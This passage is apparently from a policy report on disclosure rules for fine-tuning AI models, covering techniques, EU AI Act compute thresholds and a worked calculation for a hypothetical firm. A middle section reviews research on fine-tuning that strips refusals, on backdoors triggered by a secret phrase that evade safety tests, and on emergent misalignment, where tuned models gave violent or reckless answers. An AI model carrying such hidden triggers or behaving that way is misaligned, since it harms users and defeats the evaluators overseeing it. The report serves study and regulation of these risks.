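# Disclosure requirements for fine-tuning large AI models: what developers should report about data, methods and safeguards

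## What fine-tuning is and what a disclosure rule consists of

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, or adds small trained modules to the model. Companies fine-tune their own models before release, and outsiders also fine-tune models that others made. When an outsider does so, the original developer, who trained the model and released it or sells access to it, shares responsibility for the product with the adapter, who modified it.

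A disclosure rule for fine-tuning requires developers to report which model they started from, what data and methods they used, how the tuned model performed in tests, and what safeguards protect it from malicious use. Such a rule is needed because the original developer's documentation describes the model before fine-tuning, which can change the model's capabilities and weaken its trained refusals.

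### Pretraining and the main kinds of fine-tuning

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to make the correct token slightly more likely. In July 2026 the company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its weights. The model has 975 billion weights, and Doubleword's *Inkling* puts its training data at over 45 trillion tokens of text, images and audio.

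Pretraining yields a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers fine-tune the model to fix this. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that capability improvements increasingly come from such "post-training" work, done after pretraining. The base model is the model a fine-tuning run starts from. It may be the raw product of pretraining or a finished assistant, although some vendors use "base" only for the raw kind, as Thinking Machines does in *Models & Pricing*.

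In supervised fine-tuning, the adapter collects examples that each pair a prompt with the desired answer, and trains the model to produce those answers. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) describes a small trial with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tuned it on 98,000 Reddit posts, each labelled with its source forum, out of ten possible forums. Accuracy on 5,000 posts held back for testing rose from 41% to 78%, and the training cost less than $5.

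Many tasks have no single right answer, so an adapter can instead train the model on feedback. The model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), another AI model (RLAIF) or a program. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives an example in which a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of each score depends on whether the model picked the correct verdict out of "yes", "no" and "needs review", and half on a second model's rating of the explanation. A report that listed only the prompts from such a run would omit most of what shaped the model, because the scores determined which answers the training reinforced.

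LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses fewer computing resources to carry out either sort of training. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers. If W₀ is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the tuned model uses W₀ + BA in its place, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, set r to 32. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 2%. Training produces a LoRA module, a file of perhaps a few hundred megabytes that the adapter can load onto a copy of the base model, swap for another or merge in permanently. The module works only with the base model it was made for, so a buyer learns very little from a description of the module alone.

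Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. The imitated model does not change, and the developer may be building a new model rather than altering an existing one. Large developers also use other models this way. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, in the final phase of Inkling's training.

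### Changes that leave the weights alone

People also customise models without any training. They write detailed prompts, or they use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and hands the relevant passages to the model along with the question. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, arrange the techniques on a ladder from the lightest customisation to the heaviest:

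| Step, lightest first | What the adapter does | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Writes prompts | None |
| Settings | Adjusts values such as "temperature", which controls how random the output is | None |
| Retrieval | Has the model answer from the adapter's own documents | None |
| Custom GPT | Combines prompts and retrieval with a platform's building tool | None |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on new data or feedback, with or without LoRA | Changed, or supplemented by a module |
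| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to mimic a larger one | Changed in the smaller model only |

The ladder ranks changes by how deeply they customise a model, not by how dangerous they are. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that puts workers at risk by retrieving an outdated manual, even though none of the model's weights have been changed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts anyone who modifies another party's model as a downstream developer, whether they do so by fine-tuning, by scaffolding (software built around a model, for example to give it tools) or by other means. On that view, a rule that covers only fine-tuning is too narrow.

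There is still a practical reason to treat fine-tuning separately. An inspector with access can read prompts and document collections, but a change to billions of weights cannot be read as text. Anyone who wants to know what an adapter did has to test the tuned model or rely on the adapter's training records, which may not exist unless the adapter has a duty to keep and share them.

### Tuning at home and tuning through a service

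A small firm that makes software for clinics might fine-tune an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of clinic correspondence, then sell the result to other clinics as a tool for drafting letters.

The firm is invented, but Hou and colleagues did much the same thing, apart from the sale, at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. They tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on 14,479 physician letters and left the private details of patients and physicians in the text. The run took about 58 hours on two graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. They capped each training example at 2,000 tokens, so their letters came to 29 million tokens at most. The firm's 50 million tokens would be at least 25,000 letters under the same cap. In *GPT-Driven Radiology Report Generation with Fine-Tuned Llama 3*, Voinea, Mămuleanu and colleagues (2024)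 needed only a single consumer graphics card to tune the same model on hospital radiology reports.

If the clinic-letter firm fine-tunes the model on its own machines, nobody outside the firm sees the letters, and the firm alone holds the tuned weights, which it can copy, sell or publish. Neither the original developer nor a regulator can tell that the run took place.

Fine-tuning through a hosted service affects who has information about the process. The customer uploads data, the host trains the model, and the weights stay on the host's machines. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model, whose weights the developer does not release, only in this way. Stanford RCpedia notes that customers who tuned an OpenAI model could use it through OpenAI's interface but could not download it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a similar service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*,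 Amazon stores and manages the tuned model, uses the customer's data only for the tuning, and keeps none of that data once the job ends. The original developer may know less about the tuning than the host does. Bedrock also carries other companies' models, and AWS's *Data protection* explains that those companies have no access to the accounts in which Amazon runs their models, so they are poorly placed to report on what a Bedrock customer did.

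Some services fall between the two arrangements. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes one that the company runs for open-weight models, in which the customer's code sends batches of training data to the host's processors and the customer can download any saved version of the trained weights. The host handles the letters during the run, but the firm can take its model anywhere afterwards. At the listed price for Qwen3-8B, $0.44 per million training tokens, one pass through 50 million tokens costs $22.

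More people may also be able to see the data after the sale. AWS warns customers that a tuned model can reproduce some of its tuning data in its answers. One clinic using the clinic-letter firm's model could therefore see fragments of another clinic's letters.

Hosts look like convenient places to collect reports because each sees many runs, but it is uncertain how long that will hold for closed models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Organisations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer start after May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite among the models that customers can tune. If other hosts follow OpenAI, more tuning will move to open-weight models,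 which developers can tune entirely with an adapter without being observed.

### The five choices in a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule for fine-tuning has to specify who reports, what triggers the duty to report, what the report contains, who receives it, and when the reporter must update it. These choices depend on one another. For example, a duty to report every fine-tuning run may be workable if the report is five lines long, but not if it must include an outside audit.

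The clinic-letter firm, the original developer and, if the firm used a service, the host could each report on the firm's model, but none of them has all the information. According to AWS's *Capability 4. Providing secure access, usage, and implementation*, the customer controls the training data and the customised model, while the original developer controls the pretrained model and the data behind it. Williams and colleagues argue that adapters may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they have created, and that original developers can hardly predict every modification. Hacker and Holweg would have the original developer document the base model on standard benchmarks and the adapter test the tuned model in the setting where people will use it. They also want someone to keep the base version, so that an investigator can run the same request on both models and find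 out which stage introduced a fault.

Lawmakers can base the trigger on any change to the weights, an amount of computation (the EU has set such a threshold), a measured change in behaviour, or the purpose for which the adapter offers the model. If any change triggered the rule, it would cover Stanford's five-dollar forum classifier as well as the clinic-letter firm. Williams and colleagues warn that adapters range from individuals to large corporations and that regulation can fall hardest on the small ones, so they would limit direct duties to adapters likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. The cost of a run is a poor guide to which adapters those are, since twenty-two dollars of computing is enough to produce a model that drafts letters about real patients.

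Drafters deciding what the report should contain can start from existing templates. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. They took the idea from the sheets that accompany electrical components, according to *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021). A datasheet covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection and recommended uses, according to *What's documented in AI?* (2024). In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a page or two published with a trained model. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists its nine sections, which include the model's intended use, training and evaluation data, measured performance and known caveats. Other researchers later added data cards and then system cards, which describe a complete AI system. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) objects that model cards include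 performance figures but offer no structured way to record how the developer obtained them. For fine-tuning, model cards also lack sections devoted to the base model and to safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned mainly with fairness between social groups, and a developer fine-tuning a model could at best describe the base model under general details.

Disclosures can go to the public, business customers, a regulator or an auditor, who need different information. A clinic that buys the drafting tool should know that it was trained on real letters and may repeat them. A regulator might ask how the firm removed names, and an auditor might have to read a sample of the letters, which the firm could not lawfully post online. Full publication is also risky because an exact description of a safeguard helps people get around it. The EU's AI Act already directs some information to a limited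 audience. Williams and colleagues note that it requires providers of general-purpose AI models (the companies that place broadly capable models on the market) to make documentation available to certain users.

Drafters can easily overlook updates, but a tuned model rarely stays the same after its first sale. AWS advises customers who accidentally tune a model on confidential data to delete the model, filter the data and train a new one, and a vendor might well sell the replacement under the old name. Base models can also be withdrawn. On June 12, 2026, Thinking Machines retired more than a dozen models from its service, including Llama 3.1 8B, so an adapter tuning that model there had to switch to another base model or train elsewhere. A single report at first sale would miss such changes, while a new report after every run would overburden a small firm that retrains each month to correct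 minor errors. Drafters could instead require an update when the adapter changes the base model or adds a new source of data, and let an annual filing cover smaller runs.

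## How fine-tuning changes a model's risks

How much a disclosure rule can reasonably require from the developer of a small adapter depends on how much fine-tuning can change a model. Some developers make adapters specifically to remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally, and some training gives a model dangerous skills it lacked before. Researchers have measured these changes in experiments but know much less about the harm that follows outside the laboratory.

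### Removing refusals on purpose

Much of the later research builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, two chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5, the worst.

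Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. The original safety training used thousands or even millions of data points. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful but trained the models to put obedience first, had nearly as large an effect.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
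|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples stressing obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because the researchers paired each dataset with its own system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request.

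Both models are now obsolete, but researchers have also removed the safeguards from later ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes work that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. OpenAI tested this on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave the model extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of them and still answered difficult science questions about as well as before.

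Many people publicly share models from which they have removed the refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It also counts 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. An earlier count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which used a different method, found 11,598 such models, and Hugging Face had flagged only 16.52% of them as breaching its content policy.

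The copies would complicate a disclosure rule because most of the people who make them did not make the originals, so a report attached to an original might not accompany its copies. 10a Labs also counts models whose makers edited the weights directly, without further training. A rule that defines fine-tuning as further training would miss those models.

Someone can fine-tune a model to be harmful and hide the change from safety tests. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful responses only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, its harmfulness rate on the test instructions was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%. Adding the phrase raised the rate to 63.3%.

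### Losing refusals by accident

Alpaca is a widely used collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it for one pass still raised the model's harmfulness rate by 26.3 percentage points, a little under a third of the increase from fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards because the model forgets its safety training as it learns new material, or because training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites a later finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, tuning that teaches a model to begin every answer helpfully leaves little to stop it from completing a harmful one.

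According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), several studies found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could severely weaken a model's safety. Software that screens data for toxic content cannot catch such examples because they contain none. The format of the data may matter more than its subject. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes research that found the most damaging harmless examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematics.

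Training settings also affect a model's safety. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the Alpaca dataset, it generally lost more of its safety with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) or smaller batches. Two firms could therefore fine-tune the same base model on the same data and get models that refuse harmful requests at different rates.

Some specialised models show the same problem. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* cites safety losses in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) made a direct comparison in medicine and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical tuning. Three families of medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, became less safe. A fourth, UltraMedical, consistently became safer, and in Google's MedGemma the effect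 depended on model size. According to the researchers, tuning on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which may make it less likely to refuse requests.

UltraMedical's improvement suggests that adapters can avoid the loss if they design their fine-tuning to prevent it. One precaution is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after tuning was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%, and both rates are well above the model's original 5.5%. An adapter who reports taking this precaution has therefore not shown that it worked.

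The clinic-letter firm could easily overlook this risk, because nobody wrote its letters to cause harm. The letters are unlike Alpaca's instructions, so the experiments do not predict what would happen to the firm's model, but the firm cannot assume that the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals usually still does harmful things only in response to harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a broader change, which they called emergent misalignment. Models they had fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples began to give harmful answers to innocent questions on other subjects.

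One well-known training set paired coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. After fine-tuning on it, OpenAI's GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant hands over flawed work without saying so.

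How often the change appears depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers picked after seeing which answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences. They tuned each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two to avoid mistaking the ordinary side effects of tuning for emergent misalignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when tuned on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun when tuned on insecure code.

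GPT-4o again became misaligned, but most of the 12 fine-tuned open-weight models did not. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run.

Reckless medical advice had a stronger effect than code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on it, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. This is partly unsurprising, because the test asks about people's safety, which the training data taught the models to disregard. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful on general questions. Risky financial data had a similar effect in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on it raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

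The widest comparison is by Domingues and colleagues, who tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they computed

Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is the share of answers showing the behaviour before tuning and r₁ the share afterwards. A model whose deceptive answers rose from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it had moved halfway from its starting point to the worst possible result.

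Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect confusion. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, but the researchers caution that they applied LoRA modules to only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture. Training the rest of that model might produce a different result.

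Larger models were not clearly worse in this comparison, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that they were. The findings may be compatible, because the open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently misaligned all had more than 200 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion.

For 12 of their datasets, Domingues and colleagues also tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed. That is more reassuring than the Alpaca result from 2023. Newer models may keep their safety training better, or the researchers' gentler settings (LoRA and a low learning rate) may have protected them.

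Developers who fine-tune a model can often prevent emergent misalignment by training it less. In five of seven affected runs on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found a point where they could stop training with at least 90% of the task learned and the model not yet misaligned. OpenAI's service did not let them stop GPT-4o's training partway, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Stopping early did not work for training on reckless medical advice, because the models became misaligned as they learned the task.

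Other researchers question how stable emergent misalignment and its remedies are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also found that most of the quick recovery earlier work had attributed to a little corrective training disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites remedies that lower the overall rate of misbehavior but leave the model misbehaving in particular contexts, sometimes in response to a harmless prompt.

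Few legitimate developers would knowingly fine-tune a model on reckless advice. But they might train on harmful data by mistake, for example by tuning a coding assistant on a company's old and flawed software. Their model might also inherit misalignment from another model whose outputs it is trained on. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that number sequences written by a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment even after filtering.

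### Gains in dangerous capability

The danger from a model that does not refuse harmful requests depends on what it can do, and fine-tuning can cheaply make it more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a review by Davidson and colleagues of methods for improving finished models, including fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. Most of these methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The tests measured general ability, so they do not show how much fine-tuning adds to the skills needed to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

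Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals and also tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

The tuned model improved a good deal in biology. The released version scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it always refused, while the tuned version scored higher than human experts. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and teaching the model to use a web browser.

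Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking ability. Its scores on professional-level contests stayed within the margin of error, and no model could break into the simulated computer networks without hints. The released version had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and mishandling tools.

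OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned versions stayed below its "High" level in both fields. A model at the High level in biology would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The group's conclusion supported the decision to release gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about open-weight models in late 2026, which are much better at long tasks with tools. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace.

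The base model's training also limits what an adapter can add. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data. The model was then more than ten times as resistant to learning related skills through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. OpenAI tried a cruder measure, roughly halving several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Removing specific hazardous material may therefore work better than reducing biology data in general.

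*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require tests like OpenAI's before any developer releases a model's weights. That makes sense for the most capable models, because the developer cannot recall the weights if someone who adapts the model later finds a dangerous use for it.

### Harm outside the laboratory

The best evidence of real harm concerns image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a website for sharing image models, for variants that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, almost all of which produce realistic pictures of a particular real person. Users downloaded the tagged variants about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Creators had labelled 80% of these variants as LoRA modules. Someone can make a LoRA module from as few as 20 photographs in as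 little as 15 minutes, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

This count covers deepfake generators, and it is uncertain how many of them people made for sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5% of the variants "sexy" and far fewer "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai bans sexual pictures of real people, so creators have a reason to hide that a variant is meant for making them. In a smaller sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% of 2,083 deepfake variants depicted women. Not all the targets are famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

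Williams and colleagues, by contrast, call verifiable examples of concrete harm from adapters "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm, and that journalists tend to describe how someone misused an AI system without asking whether anyone had altered the underlying model. They think it is plausible that modified models produced at least some of the deepfakes in the news.

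The Civitai figures partly fill that gap by showing that people build and download altered models of real women on a large scale, with no sign that the women agreed. But Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and did not trace any published picture back to a variant. There is even less evidence for language models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend models without refusals, and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious. This classification indicates what the makers intended but does not measure how many people the applications hurt.

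Nobody has documented a steady run of injuries from fine-tuned language models, as opponents of a disclosure rule can fairly point out. But documented cases would be rare even if injuries were common, because nobody records which model produced a harmful output or which model that one was built from. This is a good reason to make developers who fine-tune models keep records that an investigator could consult later, but a weaker reason to make all of them file a full report in advance.

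### What a report's reader would need to know

A description of the training data alone would not reveal most of these changes. Harmless data can weaken refusals, and ten innocuous-looking examples can remove them. To detect this, a reader needs to know which base model the developer used and how often the model refused the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data would help explain a bad result. A model trained to comply with harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase would pass the refusal test, so if someone suspects deliberate concealment, an investigator has to see the training examples.

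Emergent misalignment shows up only in tests on subjects other than the one the model was tuned for. If the clinic-letter firm checked only the quality of its letters, it would not find out that the model had begun to give reckless answers elsewhere. A single overall score can also mislead. Domingues and colleagues found that eight models tuned on insecure code gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, although the models had become measurably more discriminatory.

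A small firm that fine-tunes a model will find it harder to report on dangerous capabilities than on refusals. It can test how the original and fine-tuned models respond to a list of harmful requests, but it cannot repeat OpenAI's biology tests, which relied on specialists and unpublished questions. It can report what subjects its fine-tuning data covered and which tools it gave the model. Readers would have to rely on the original developer to report what the base model can do once its refusals are removed.

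## Which modifications trigger a duty to report

Under the EU's AI Act, adapters have to report only on large modifications, with size measured mainly by the computation used in training. The clinic-letter firm used about 100,000 times less than the EU's threshold. California also sets its threshold in computation, as does a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. Such thresholds are easy to check, but they miss many of the changes most worth reporting. Researchers have proposed other triggers, based on how a model's behaviour changes or on what could go wrong, but these take more work to apply.

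### How an adapter becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, but its articles do not explain when someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". When a model is modified, Recital 109 limits the provider's duties to the modification.

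Hacker and Holweg argue against reading Recital 109 as addressing only the original provider, though they note that a lawyer could read it that way. Their reason is that the original provider often does not know that anyone has tuned its model. The narrow reading would also mean that if an organisation tuned one of the most capable models on posts from a hate forum, nobody would have to assess the risks of the resulting chatbot.

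The European Commission, which enforces these duties, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under these guidelines, a developer who adapts a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety, that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that processors perform).

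Because a significant change is hard to establish, the guidelines add an indicative threshold. The adapter counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. An adapter who does not know that figure and cannot estimate it uses a substitute:

| What the adapter knows about the original model | Threshold for the modification |
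|---|---|
| Its training computation, or enough to estimate it | One third of that figure |
| Not enough to estimate it, and the model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Not enough to estimate it, and the model is an ordinary general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The Commission uses 10²³ as the approximate dividing line between general-purpose models and lesser ones. Almost every model in each class took more computation to train than the class minimum, so the substitute thresholds are usually lower, and therefore stricter, than the true one. A developer whose modification comes close to a substitute threshold therefore has a reason to ask the original developer how much computation the model actually took.

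The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. It expects a modification that meets the threshold to involve a lot of new data and to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It concedes that few modifications currently qualify, and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking".

The threshold applies only to developers who modify another provider's model. In the Commission's view, a company that tunes its own model never creates a new one, because a model's lifecycle begins with the main pretraining run and includes everything its provider does to it afterwards. The company must still keep its documentation up to date. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, only the final text explicitly limits the threshold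 to other developers. For fine-tuning services, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model, and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor.

The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

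### What the duty covers and who is exempt

An adapter who becomes a provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and give information to companies that build the model into their products. The adapter must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification. If the clinic-letter firm crossed the threshold, it would have to describe its letters and its training run, but not the trillions of tokens used to train the base model. An adapter based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

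If the original model has systemic risk, an adapter who crosses the threshold also becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, and so has much heavier duties. The adapter must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the notification, the adapter states the amount of computation to two significant figures and explains how they estimated it.

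Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Licences limited to research do not qualify, nor do those that require a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. The clinic-letter firm sells its model and keeps the weights private, so it could not claim the exemption even if its base model were fully open. The Commission disregards payments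 between microenterprises, which might help if the firm and its customers were that small, but the firm would still have to publish weights that may reproduce parts of patients' letters.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, testing models, ordering a model's withdrawal and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests included extra questions for providers whose models have systemic risk.

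The European Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. Its official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), has the text of July 18, 2025 and lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on these models to April and July 2026, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes.

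### The calculation for the clinic-letter firm

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the computation C needed to train a typical large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

Suppose that the firm's base model, with 8 billion weights, saw 15 trillion tokens in training. The firm then tunes it on 50 million tokens of letters:

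| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Threshold | One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Tuning on the letters | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

The threshold is 100,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. Even the substitute threshold for ordinary models is almost 14,000 times that amount. If the firm used LoRA, the fine-tuning would fall further short because the processors would skip part of the work for the frozen weights.

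Because the original training and the fine-tuning involve the same number of weights, the rule reduces to comparing token counts. A firm that adapts a model becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The threshold here is 5 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 billion letters of 2,000 tokens each. Training on that many would cost $2.2 million at the same Thinking Machines price that put the firm's run at $22.

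Adapters can also estimate computation from their hardware by multiplying the number of processors by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Erlangen hospital team ran two processors for about 58 hours. Even if each had performed 400 trillion operations per second throughout, the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is below the same threshold by a factor of more than 1,000.

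### What a compute threshold misses

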